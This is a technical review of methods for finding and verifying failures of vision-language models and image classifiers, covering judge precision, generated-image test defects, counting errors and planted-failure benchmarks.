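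Among the reported failures, DASH's automatic pipeline makes fewer errors than POPE, as Augustin and colleagues conclude, but this doesn't show that its detector is more accurate than the people who labelled COCO. DASH searches for pictures that mislead the VLM, so a larger share of its candidates are real failures to begin with. The same detector would have lower precision with a VLM that rarely reports absent objects.

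Neuhaus and Hein found far more mistakes among the "yes" labels, of which 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% ambiguous. Many of the wrong ones named a similar object, such as "motorcycle" for a scooter or "broccoli" for parsley. Wrong "no" labels were usually for objects that are hard to see, such as people in the background. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) had already reported similar problems in POPE, including a plate labelled as a bowl.

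Wrong "yes" labels raise the scores of models that often answer "yes". Among 17 VLMs, InternVL2.5-26B had the highest average F1 score with the original labels but came tenth after Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous questions. InternVL2.5-78B, which answers "yes" less often, rose from twelfth to second.

### How often people agree with a VLM judge

Jain and colleagues trained a questioner to make VLMs fail, and used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each question was valid and whether the target model's answer was right. A valid question had to be well formed, self-contained, unambiguous and impossible to answer without the picture. Crowd workers, five per example, agreed with Gemini on 80% of 2,000 validity decisions and 75% of 1,200 decisions about answers. Jain and colleagues call this strong agreement and say that the human judgements confirm the trained questioner's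 advantage.

The 80% agreement on whether questions are valid is only 8 points above chance. Gemini accepted about 83% of the trained questioner's questions, so people who accepted the same share at random would agree with it 72% of the time. The 75% agreement on answers is a larger improvement over chance, because Gemini marked about 48% of answers as wrong, and random choices at that rate would agree half the time. These calculations assume that the samples had the same mix as the overall results.

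An agreement rate also doesn't determine the precision. If Gemini marked 48% of the 1,200 answers as wrong, that is 576 reported failures, and it disagreed with people on 300 answers:

- If half of the disagreements were false alarms, 74% of the reported failures would be real.
- If all of them were false alarms, 48% would be real.
- If all of them were errors that Gemini missed, every reported failure would be real.

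To estimate precision, a developer needs to know how often people confirmed the answers that the judge marked as wrong.

These figures apply only to the evaluation. During training, another VLM, Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, judged the answers. If its mistakes steered training away from any kinds of failure, using a more accurate judge later can't recover them.

### VLTest's four-part check

VLTest, by Duan and colleagues, simplifies the judge's task by starting from a question with a known answer. It then changes the picture, the text or both, and the judge only has to decide whether the known answer still applies. It looks in particular for joint failures, where the target model handles each change alone but fails when both are present.

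To establish this, VLTest tests four versions of each input, which Duan and colleagues call cells. In one example, the altered picture has different shading, and "What color are the donuts?" becomes "Which color do these donuts have?". The target model answered as follows:

| | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| **Original picture** | brown | brown |
| **Altered picture** | brown | yellow |

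Tests of the two changes on their own would have found nothing wrong.

VLTest alters pictures with VQGAN, a model that turns a picture into a grid of codes and back. It replaces some of the most frequent codes to change the picture's content. But encoding and decoding a picture can also change small details, and this alone altered the target model's answer for 4% to 9% of the starting inputs, depending on the model and task. VLTest therefore uses a decoded copy as the "original" picture in all tests, so that the inputs it compares differ only in the intended changes.

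The judge, Llama-4-Maverick, receives the original input and its known answer for reference. It decides whether the known answer still applies before it receives the target model's answer, so that the target model's answer can't influence this decision. It then assesses the target model's answer and accepts synonyms of the known one.

VLTest reports a joint failure only if the known answer still applies in every version of the input and the target model is wrong only when both changes are present. This procedure rejected 22.5% of 110,152 candidates. Checking the input with both changes accounted for 19.7 percentage points, and checking the two single changes added 2.8. The single-change checks rejected few candidates because VLTest had already selected combinations whose parts the target model answered correctly. These checks mainly show that the failure requires both changes.

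The input with both changes also needs its own check, because in 8.3% of the candidates neither change alone altered the correct answer, but the two together did.

A joint failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model has trouble combining picture and text. Each change may simply make the right answer a little less likely, until the two together tip the balance. Duan and colleagues tested this using the margin, the difference between the model's scores for the right answer and for the wrong one it eventually gave. If the effects simply add up, the margin with both changes should be

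margin(picture changed) + margin(text changed) − margin(neither changed)

Suppose the margin is 3 for the original, 1 with the altered picture and 1.5 with the reworded question. The predicted margin is 1 + 1.5 − 3 = −0.5, so adding the two effects is enough to explain the failure. This was true of 83.5% of the joint failures for which the margin could be calculated. In the other 16.5%, the model failed although the formula predicted a correct answer.

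#### Why VLTest's precision is high

Nine graduate students checked a sample of VLTest's reports to produce the precision of 88.8% to 94.6% mentioned in the first section. They decided on the right answer before they saw the target model's. The figures for joint failures have a large uncertainty because each is based on fewer than 40 examples. For visual reasoning, for instance, the estimate is 89.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 75% to 97%.

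The judge is only partly responsible for the high precision. It confirmed 81.7% of all candidates, and the students agreed with 85% to 95% of its rejections in a sample of joint candidates. Suppose that 92% of the confirmed failures and 10% of the rejected ones are real. Then 1,000 candidates would divide as follows:

| | Real failures | Not failures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge confirms | 752 | 65 |
| Judge rejects | 18 | 165 |

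In this rough estimate, the judge wrongly confirms 65 of the 230 candidates that are not failures, or 28%. Precision is still 92% because 77% of the candidates the judge receives are real failures. VLTest reaches that high share by filtering out many unsuitable changes beforehand and considering only answers that differ from the known one. The same judge's precision would be much lower if it had to find a few errors among thousands of correct answers.

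### Counting and fine detail

Few studies test VLMs as judges of other models' visual mistakes, but many test how well VLMs answer visual questions themselves. A VLM that can't count the chairs in a picture is unlikely to notice that another model has miscounted them, unless the wrong count is far off or the judge is given the correct one.

*Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that VLMs counted fairly accurately when a picture contained fewer than ten objects, and became less accurate as the number rose above 40. They also struggled to count small parts, such as animals' legs. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) reports that VLMs had particular difficulty with pictures that contain several types of object. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning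 in Counting*, tested seven VLMs and found that the spatial arrangement of the objects and the presence of distracting objects also strongly affected the counts.

Newer models still have trouble with exact counts. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes a test in which a model must count how often each colour occurs in a 3D object and get every count right. The best VLM succeeded 7.2% of the time, compared with 93.3% for people. When asked directly for the most frequent colours, 12 of the models gave answers that matched their own counts for only 21.6% of the objects. A judge with this inconsistency could reach different verdicts depending on whether its prompt asks for a count or a comparison.

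VLTest's precision was lowest for visual reasoning, where the text is a statement about two pictures and its truth often depends on a number or a word such as "all". The students found that the judge sometimes did not notice that the right answer had changed. However, the differences in precision between tasks are small compared with the uncertainty of the estimates.

A program trained to recognise a VLM's errors from the VLM's internal activity could avoid the need for a second VLM. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) warns that such programs can seem more accurate than they are. Those that used the vision encoder's activity scored highly, probably because they had learned to recognise crowded scenes, where VLMs make more counting errors. In a discovery pipeline, such a program could flag correct counts in crowded pictures as wrong and miss wrong counts in simple ones.

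### Errors that the judge shares with the target model

The precision formula uses one catch rate for all errors, but a judge catches far fewer of the errors that come from a weakness it shares with the target model. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, often undercounts. If the target model and the judge both count 12 sheep in a picture of 14, the judge will accept the wrong answer.

Suppose the target model miscounts in 100 of 200 crowded pictures, and the judge makes the same mistake in 80 of those. The judge flags only the other 20, so the measured error rate is 10% instead of 50%, and the pipeline may not report crowded pictures as a weakness.

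Human labels can hide errors in the same way. In the version of POPE that asks about randomly chosen absent objects, InternVL2.5-26B wrongly said that an object was present 60 times according to the original labels and 111 times according to Neuhaus and Hein's corrected labels. In many of the additional cases, the VLM had probably made the same mistake as the person who labelled the picture, such as calling a scooter a motorcycle.

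Checking reported failures doesn't reveal this problem, because the missed errors are among the answers the judge accepted. In the earlier example with an error rate of 5%, the judge accepts 9,075 answers, of which 50 are wrong, so a person would have to check about 180 accepted answers to find one missed error. Checking accepted answers on one suspected weakness, such as crowded pictures, would find shared errors faster than checking a random sample.

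A judge from another model family may share fewer weaknesses with the target model. Duan and colleagues chose Llama-4-Maverick as the judge because none of their target models belonged to its family. They also avoided SigLIP, an image-text encoder, when filtering altered inputs, because two of the model families they tested build on it. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the target models and the verifier used in training all came from the Qwen family. The questioner may therefore have received no reward for finding weaknesses that the verifier shared with the targets. But even unrelated VLMs can share common weaknesses, such as miscounting.

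A judge is more reliable when it has information that the target model doesn't. For example, a simulator records the exact number of pedestrians in a scene, so the judge doesn't have to count them in the image. VLTest's known answers help in a similar way, but the judge still has to notice whether an alteration has removed one of the 14 sheep.

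## When the generated image is at fault

A pipeline that tests on generated pictures often takes the correct answer from the prompt, which works only if the picture matches it. Generated pictures can distort a test in three ways:

- The picture lacks something that the prompt specified, so the reference answer is wrong.
- The picture has the right content but differs from the photographs that the target model will receive in use.
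- The generator draws only a narrow range of scenes, so the pipeline never tests the target model on others.

Wrong reference answers produce false reports. Unrepresentative pictures can suggest the wrong cause or error rate, and a narrow range of scenes hides failures.

### When the picture doesn't match the prompt

If the prompt specifies a chair with five legs and the generator draws four, the pipeline counts the correct answer, "four", as a failure and the wrong answer, "five", as a success. Such mismatches are rare when the prompt only names an object. Wiles and colleagues report that their generator drew the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts. But their classifier failed on only 0.48% of the generated flies, and when a model fails that rarely, even a 1% mismatch rate would produce more false reports of failure than real ones.

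The problem is worst for counts, negation and relations between objects, because both generators and target models handle these poorly. They were probably trained on similar data, in which nearly all chairs have four legs and few captions mention what is absent. They can also share components, since many generators use CLIP's text encoder and many VLMs use its vision encoder. The newer generator Qwen-Image encodes its prompts with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM that Jain and colleagues used as a target model.

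As a result, many reference answers are wrong on exactly the inputs where a tester expects the target model to fail. A high failure rate then looks plausible, so the tester has little reason to inspect the pictures. Automatic checks are also weak on these inputs. For example, CLIP can't reliably remove pictures of cloudy skies from a test of "a sky without clouds" if it gives "a sky with clouds" and "a sky without clouds" nearly the same vector.

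### How well current generators follow prompts

Generators now handle simple prompts well. GenEval, a common test, uses object detectors to check which objects a picture contains, along with their positions, number and colours. The method in *RAISE* (2026), which repeatedly refines the prompt and picture, scored 0.94 out of 1 overall, with 100% on two-object prompts and 98% on colours, but it needed an average of 18.6 pictures per prompt. *EPIC* (2026) describes GenEval as substantially saturated. It also reports an audit whose results differed from those of GenEval's evaluator in every category, including counting and position, which suggests that the evaluator is out of date. GenEval doesn't test negation, so a high score isn't evidence that a generator can handle it.

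Counts above ten are still a serious problem. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, had people count the objects in pictures from five open generators without seeing the requested number. The table shows how often the count was exact for requests of 12 to 30 objects. The last column shows how often a VLM that counts perfectly would fail a test that takes its answers from the prompts:

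| Generator | Exact count | Perfect counter marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0% | 100% |
| SDXL | 3% | 97% |
| SD3.5-Medium | 4% | 96% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 13% | 87% |
| Qwen-Image | 21% | 79% |

These percentages are rough because they come from 16 types of object with one random seed each. FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image drew more objects when the prompt specified more, up to about 25. SD3.5-Medium typically drew between four and nine objects, regardless of the number specified.

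The decline continues at higher counts. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) used three detectors to score nine systems on requests for up to 100 objects. A score of 1 means an exact count, and the score falls in proportion to the relative error. FLUX.2 [dev] scored 0.56 for requests of 1 to 25 objects and 0.08 for 76 to 100. Scores for the five commercial systems also fell steeply, although the OpenAI pictures date from early 2025, when ChatGPT used DALL-E 3. Scores above 50 objects are less reliable because the people who counted the objects often disagreed.

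Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that part of the decline comes from objects merging. If a generator places n objects independently in M possible positions, and objects in the same position merge, the expected number of visible objects is

M · [1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ]

With 100 positions, merging removes an average of 0.4 objects when the prompt requests 10 and 4.0 when it requests 30, so tripling the number requested increases the loss about ninefold. Prompts that specified a grid, which should prevent merging, scored better (0.45) than prompts for a natural scene (0.31). Merging can't explain pictures with more objects than requested.

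Neither counting study includes GPT-Image-2.5, an OpenAI generator that *GenOlympiad* (2026) cites, so the newest generators may do better.

### When the picture is unlike the photographs

A picture can match its prompt and still be a poor test. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) generated pictures of plates in the grass with Stable Diffusion, and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of them. The generated plates were almost all empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, so the result doesn't show that the classifier can't recognise plates in the grass.

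To separate the two explanations, Vendrow and colleagues made the generator imitate ImageNet's plates. They used Textual Inversion, which keeps the generator's weights fixed and learns a vector for a new "word", in this case the vector that best helps the generator reconstruct ImageNet's training pictures of plates. Prompts can then combine this word with any setting. The classifier recognised 90% of the new plates in general, 75% of those in the grass and only 6% of empty ones. Real photographs of a plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, supported the conclusion that emptiness was the main cause, so the classifier did have a serious weakness, but the original prompt described it wrongly.

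Generated pictures are often easier for models to classify than photographs. Wiles and colleagues' classifier failed on 0.11% of generated Persian cats but on 16% of those in ImageNet. For flies, the rates were 0.48% and 8%, and for crayfish 0.93% and 18%. They suggest that the generator produces more typical examples. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP recognised 94% to 96% of their generated objects, even with unusual backgrounds and materials, but only 75% of ImageNet pictures. A low failure rate on generated pictures therefore doesn't show that a model will do well on photographs.

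### When the generator draws too few kinds of scene

Wiles and colleagues looked at 100 generated images of crayfish and found that 9% showed blue ones, although only about one in 10,000 real crayfish is blue. A search based on these images would test blue crayfish about 900 times too often. Generated images may also leave out some real scenes entirely. ImageNet contains a photograph of a lawnmower falling from the sky, which a generator is very unlikely to produce from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a lawnmower".

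Checking the pictures by hand doesn't solve this problem. If SD3.5-Medium draws seven desks instead of 25, a person can correct the reference answer to seven, but the target model still never receives a picture of 25 desks. Yue and Vance started the generator from a noisy picture of the objects in a grid and got the requested number in 59% of pictures, compared with 4% from the prompt alone. But a test made this way would mostly contain neat rows, which a VLM might count more easily than objects arranged naturally.

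### SABRE's combination of generation, filtering and human review

Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SABRE*, use generated pictures but have people check every test they keep. The tester writes a description of what to test and how to construct the pictures, chooses a question format, and can define the fields that each test must contain. The pipeline then has five steps:

1. GPT-5.4 turns this description into individual specifications, each with prompts for the pictures, questions and reference answers. A program rejects duplicates and specifications with missing or inconsistent fields.
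2. An image generator draws the scene. For many tests, an image editor then changes one thing, such as replacing a roll of masking tape in a warehouse with a bagel.
3. A filtering VLM, Gemini 3.5 Flash, answers the questions. The program discards the tests that it answers correctly.
4. People check that the picture shows what it should, that the question is clear and that the reference answer is right. They can correct the question or the answer, or reject the test.
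5. If only part of a picture is faulty, the reviewer draws a box around it and the program repairs that area.

The repair program sends only the marked area and a little of its surroundings to the editor, so the rest of the picture can't change. It then combines the repaired patch P̃ with the original patch P using

P* = A · P̃ + (1 − A) · P

where A is 1 in the centre of the repair and falls gradually to 0 at the edge, which avoids a visible seam. In a test with 20 people and 20 pictures, participants preferred this method to three alternatives in 374 of 400 comparisons. The test covered only the removal of objects.

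#### Why keeping failures also keeps defective pictures

The filter in step 3 keeps tests on which the filtering VLM's answer differs from the reference answer, so it selects difficult tests but also tends to keep tests whose reference answer is wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tests are defective in this way, and the VLM's answer differs from the reference in 90 of them. If the VLM is wrong on 30% of the 900 sound tests, the filter keeps 270 sound and 90 defective tests, and the defective share rises from 10% to 25%. If a better VLM is wrong on only 5% of the sound tests, the filter keeps 45 sound and 90 defective tests, and the defective share is two-thirds. For the same reason, a judge's precision falls as the target model improves.

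Lan and colleagues estimate that, for tests with replaced objects, the filter keeps about 50 of every 100 candidates. Reviewers then accept 30, repair 10 and reject 10, so about 40% of what the filter keeps is unusable as it stands. They estimate that processing 100 candidates costs $17 to $22 for the models and takes 35 to 70 minutes of human work. Reviewers see the reference answer and the filtering VLM's answer as they decide, which could influence them in unclear cases.

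#### Scores on the four subsets

The main benchmark, SABRE-Prior, tests whether VLMs rely on what they see or on what is usually true. It has 600 pictures and 1,000 questions in four subsets of 100 cases each:

- **Context** replaces an expected object with an unexpected one, such as a laboratory microscope with a toaster.
- **Texture** gives an object an unusual material, such as fur on a ceramic mug.
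- **Attribute** changes the number of parts, as with a five-legged chair, and the VLM has to count them.
- **Language Elicitation** includes questions that the picture can't answer, such as what is inside a closed box. The correct choice is "unknown".

Context and Texture have two yes-or-no questions about the original picture and two about the edited one. A VLM gets credit for a case only if all four answers are right, which random guessing would achieve about 6% of the time. Lan and colleagues tested six VLMs in July 2026:

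| VLM | Context | Texture | Attribute | Language Elicitation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 40% | 17% | 58% | 31.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7% | 52% | 17% | 17% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3% | 46% | 14% | 29% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 52% | 26% | 11% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 28% | 20% | 23% | 18.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 4% | 28% | 16% | 23% | 17.8% |

At least four of the six models had reasoning switched off, so the scores don't show how well these models do when they reason before answering. The filter also makes the scores lower than they would be on a random sample of such pictures. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored between 60% and 90% on five existing benchmarks about similar weaknesses, although these use other question formats. Gemini's 52% on Texture is surprising, because the filter should have removed cases Gemini answers correctly. Repairs or changes between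 runs could be the cause, but Lan and colleagues don't explain the score.

The low Context scores come mostly from one of the four questions, whether the replaced object is still visible in the edited picture. Gemini never answered it correctly, and the others did in 3% to 33% of cases. They recognised the new object much more often, in 52% to 88% of cases. A VLM may report the replaced masking tape because tape is common in warehouses. But the filter also tends to select pictures in which the editor left traces of the tape, so this result depends heavily on how well the reviewers spotted such traces. A bias towards answering "yes" may also contribute, since GPT-5.4 and Grok reported the new object in about a third of the original pictures, which did not contain it.

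#### The control with real photographs

Lan and colleagues made 20 Attribute cases from real photographs to test whether flaws in generated images caused the low scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 6 of the 20 correctly (30%), compared with 26 of the 100 generated cases (26%). They conclude that these flaws are not the main reason the cases are difficult.

The sample is too small to support much more than that. The 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 20 is about 12% to 54%. If Gemini's true accuracy on such photographs were 50%, nearly twice its score on the generated cases, it would still get six or fewer right about 6% of the time.

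The second problem is that the photographs went through the same editing as the generated images, and a larger sample wouldn't solve it. An editor still had to add the chair's fifth leg, and the question is about that leg. If Gemini miscounts because the editor draws legs that blend into the background, it will miscount in both sets of images. The control therefore tests whether the generated scene around the object causes the errors, but not whether the edit does.

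It is also unclear whether the 20 cases went through the filter. If they did, their low score partly results from the selection. If they didn't, Lan and colleagues compared an unselected set with one selected for difficulty. The control covers only one subset and one VLM, the one that did the filtering.

### How failures on generated pictures compare with photographs

Several classifier studies used unedited photographs. In their first check, Wiles and colleagues took 30 photographs from Google Image Search for each of four descriptions. The classifier labelled two of the 30 flies on flowers "bee", but none of the 30 ordinary flies. It labelled four of the 30 crayfish in nets "chainlink fence", but none of the 30 ordinary crayfish. If the nets and flowers made no difference, all four crayfish errors would still fall among the net photographs about 6% of the time, and both fly errors among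 the flower photographs about 25% of the time. Both results are in the expected direction, but neither is strong evidence by itself.

Zhang and colleagues built ImageNet-D by generating pictures of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, then keeping those that four models all misclassified. This favours defective pictures even more than SABRE's selection does, because all four models usually disagree with the label when a picture shows the wrong object and rarely do when it shows the right one. They therefore had people check that the main object was recognisable, which left 4,835 pictures. For comparison, they selected ImageNet photographs that the same four models misclassified. Other models were no more accurate on these photographs than on the generated pictures, but the photographs didn't show the same scenes, so the comparison can't establish whether CLIP would also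 mistake a real bench in a swimming pool for swimming trunks.

The table compares error rates on generated pictures and photographs, including some results from earlier sections:

| Work | Error | Generated pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | fly on a flower labelled "bee" | 0.72% | 2 of 30 |
| Wiles and colleagues | crayfish in a net labelled "chainlink fence" | 1.73% | 4 of 30 |
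| Wiles and colleagues | white feather boa labelled "Maltese dog" | 42% | none of about 100 |
| Metzen and colleagues | orange minivan labelled "snowplow" by ConvNeXt-B | 1% | 6 of 16 |
| Zhang and colleagues | any error by CLIP ViT-B/16 on selected pictures | 78% | 89%, other scenes |
| Lan and colleagues | wrong count of parts by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74 of 100 | 14 of 20, edited |

All the failures except the feather boa also occurred on photographs, but the error rates often differed greatly. Generated pictures are therefore more useful for finding candidate failures than for measuring how often they occur. Repeating a test with a second generator, as Wiles and colleagues did with DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, rules out the peculiarities of one generator as the cause, but not those that many generators share.

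### What a sufficient control would need

A sufficient control for SABRE would include photographs that no editor has changed. Many Context cases are easy to stage. Someone can photograph a warehouse shelf with a roll of tape, replace the tape with a bagel and take the picture again. Together with the existing pictures, this gives three versions of the same test:

| Version | Scene | Bagel |
|---|---|---|
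| Generated and edited | drawn by the generator | drawn by the editor |
| Edited photograph | real | drawn by the editor |
| Staged photograph | real | real |

If a VLM fails more often on generated scenes than on edited photographs, the generated scenes are probably making the test harder. If it fails more often on edited than on staged photographs, the editing is probably at fault. Similar failure rates in all three versions would be good evidence that the unexpected object itself causes the errors. Each version should also include the original scene with the tape, because a VLM that does worse on all generated pictures may have no particular problem with bagels.

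The comparison needs enough pictures to detect a difference that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 26% to 46%, a tester needs about 90 pictures of each kind. All versions should go through the same filter, or preferably none. The comparison should include VLMs that took no part in the filtering, and people should decide on the right answers from the pictures alone.

Photographs from a search engine are a weaker substitute because they can differ from the intended test in the same way the generated pictures do. When Vendrow and colleagues searched Bing for plates with utensils, nearly all the plates were empty, as in Stable Diffusion's pictures. A tester who used these photographs to check the failure on plates in the grass could easily have confirmed the wrong cause.

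## Measuring how many failures a method finds and how many are real

A developer can estimate a method's precision by checking a random sample of the failures it reports. If the method reports 2,000 failures and people confirm 180 of the 200 sampled, precision is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 93%. Coverage also depends on the real failures that the method missed, and there is no list of those to sample from.

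Even in a restricted search space, the result depends on what counts as one failure. When Chaudhary and colleagues picked sets of driving concepts at random, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 38% of them. If those sets are typical of the roughly 88 million permitted ones, Haiku has over 30 million failure modes. Revelio's best search found 121. Most of the 30 million are probably variants of a few faults, so the 121 could include nearly all of these faults or only one.

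Researchers instead plant known failures, check whether people learn something true from the results, or count something that should rise with coverage.

### Planted failures in Domino's tests

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known weak slice. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted three types of slice:

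- **Rare:** a subclass makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data.
- **Correlation:** the label often occurs together with something else, such as birds with sky, so the model may learn to rely on it.
- **Noisy labels:** 1% to 30% of the labels in a subclass are wrong.

Eyuboglu and colleagues kept a trained model only if its accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the slice than elsewhere. But a trained model may also have weaknesses that nobody planted. If a method correctly reports that the model fails on blurred photographs, for example, that still counts as a miss. The researchers therefore also simulated models by drawing predictions at random, with more errors inside the slice and no pattern to the errors outside it.

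Precision-at-10 is the share of the top ten images in a discovered group that belong to the planted slice. The program uses only the best match among all discovered groups, so reporting other groups that are not real failures doesn't lower the score. Despite its name, the score therefore doesn't measure the share of reported groups that are real failures. Ten correct images are enough for a perfect score, even if the slice has a thousand.

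Even with a lenient score, Domino identified only 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods identified at most 23%. For photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

### SpotCheck's complete list of failures

Plumb and colleagues designed SpotCheck as a test in which they knew every weakness of the model. It generates simple pictures of coloured shapes and trains a classifier to say whether a picture contains a square. To plant a weakness, it mislabels every training picture of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. The classifiers were right on about 99% of the other pictures and almost none of the planted kind, so they could have few weaknesses besides the planted ones.

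A complete list makes it possible to measure both missed and false discoveries. Let T be the set of pictures in a planted weakness and R a group that a method reports. R belongs to T if

|R ∩ T| / |R| ≥ 0.8

which means that at least 80% of the group shows the weakness. The method has found T if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of T. Two scores follow:

- **Discovery rate:** the share of planted weaknesses that the method has found.
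- **False discovery rate:** the share of reported groups that belong to no planted weakness.

Suppose a model has one weakness, with 100 pictures, and a method reports three groups in this order:

| Group | Pictures | Of these, in the weakness | Belongs to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 (90%) | yes |
| B | 30 | 15 (50%) | no |
| C | 40 | 38 (95%) | yes |

If A and C don't overlap, they contain 83 of the 100 pictures, so the discovery rate is 100%. One of the three groups is false, so the false discovery rate is 33%. Letting several groups cover one weakness makes sense because a person who reads "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can conclude that the model fails on zebras.

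The false discovery rate makes weak methods look somewhat better than they are. Plumb and colleagues calculated it only for models in which the method found at least one weakness, and only for the highest-ranked groups, down to the last one that contributed to a discovery. The abbreviation FDR can also be confusing, because Jain and colleagues use it for "failure discovery rate", the share of valid questions that the target model gets wrong. Their questioner is designed to raise that rate.

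Plumb and colleagues tested four methods on 100 models with one to three weaknesses each. One of them, Barlow, fits a decision tree to the features of a separate network. They then repeated the test with COCO photographs, planting weaknesses such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in models that detect animals:

| Method | Discovery rate, drawn shapes | False discovery rate, drawn shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
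|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The results were much worse on photographs, although Plumb and colleagues had lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%. They could not calculate a false discovery rate for photographs, because these models probably also have natural weaknesses, and a group that matches no planted weakness may be one of them. They warn against treating the results for drawn shapes as estimates for realistic data. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) later reused the test to compare its own method, InfEmbed, with PlaneSpot on SpotCheck's pictures.

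### Planting errors without training

Training a model on wrong labels doesn't always produce the intended weakness. In Plumb and colleagues' test with photographs, only 65 of 90 models learned all the intended weaknesses, and the researchers excluded the other 25. Metzen and colleagues avoid this problem by changing how an already trained classifier makes its predictions.

Their classifier uses CLIP to label a picture as a car or a truck by comparing it with a sentence for each. To plant an error on red vans in forests, for example, they add three sentences: one for a red car, one for a car in a forest and one for a van. The classifier takes the lowest of the picture's similarities to these three sentences and counts it in favour of "truck". This value is high only if the picture matches all three, so the classifier tends to mistake red vans in forests for trucks but still recognises most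 other cars.

Metzen and colleagues planted 20 such errors, one at a time, and had PromptAttack rank all 100 combinations of colour, background and type by how badly the classifier did on them. A perfect ranking puts the planted combination first. The rankings were close to their best with 16 generated pictures per combination, and worse with very few. Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked much better than two newer versions, which followed the prompts less faithfully.

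This test shows whether PromptAttack can identify a failure among combinations it has already listed, but not how often a real failure is missing from the list. The planted errors also depend on sentences that CLIP can match to pictures, so the test excludes any failure that is hard to put into words.

### Natural errors that experts have grouped

*GH-ESD* introduces GESD, a test set built from naturally occurring errors rather than planted ones. The team ran four object detectors and a segmentation model on more than 12,000 images of everyday scenes, streets and faces, and collected the mistakes. Three computer vision researchers then studied the mistakes and defined 21 groups for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these groups and correcting the objects' outlines.

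The last step replaces every prediction outside the 42 groups with the correct answer. This makes the list complete, because the only remaining errors are in the groups. But it also removes the unrelated mistakes that make natural failures hard to find, and any systematic failure that the three experts overlooked, so a method that discovered such a failure would get no credit for it.

The scores also depend on how many results a tester looks at. GH-ESD's precision fell from 78% for the top five results to 66% for the top 20, and HiBug2's fell from 73% to 53%. The gap between them grew from 5 to 13 percentage points, so comparing only the top five results would make the methods look almost equally good.

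### Why planted failures may be easier to find

Planted failures differ from natural ones in several ways that probably make them easier to find. SpotCheck's models fail on nearly every picture of the planted kind and almost no others, whereas a natural failure may raise the error rate from 5% to 30%. Researchers must also define a planted failure by a label or attribute they already have, so it always has a name. The tests plant at most a few failures per model, and Plumb and colleagues found that every method did worse as the number rose.

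The way researchers choose a method's settings adds to this advantage. Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 models whose weaknesses they knew, which a developer with a new model can't do. The choice of settings matters, since two settings of Spotlight with nearly the same average result differed greatly in how well they found broad and narrow weaknesses.

Scores from trained models can also understate a method's true coverage, because the method gets no credit for finding a natural weakness. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted weaknesses resemble natural ones. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods under the same conditions than for estimating what share of a real model's failures a method will find.

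### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A developer acts on a belief such as "the model misses stop signs in snow", so a discovered group is useful only if it leads to a correct belief. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* tested this with the natural errors of a classifier trained on COCO. For each of five types of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), the researchers selected the top four groups from Domino and from PlaneSpot. As a baseline, they made groups of randomly chosen errors.

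Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they saw up to 20 images and wrote down where they thought the model did badly. This gave 180 hypotheses, three for each of the 60 groups.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find images that might match it and confirmed up to 40 by hand. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that type of object. They found enough images to check 136 hypotheses:

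| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Images that matched the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had the higher discovery rate in Plumb and colleagues' test with photographs, so success with planted failures may not predict which method helps people more. PlaneSpot's 49% is not by itself evidence that it works, because people in the baseline condition, who looked at errors that no method had sorted, were right about a third of the time.

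Groups that looked consistent were no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. The researchers suggest this is because the methods tend to select images the model got wrong and leave out similar ones it got right.

People also disagreed about which weakness a group showed. All three participants described different weaknesses for 30% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. They all described the same weakness for only 25%, including one PlaneSpot group for which everyone wrote that the model failed on broccoli on pizza. A test that has one person or one language model name each group would not reveal this disagreement.

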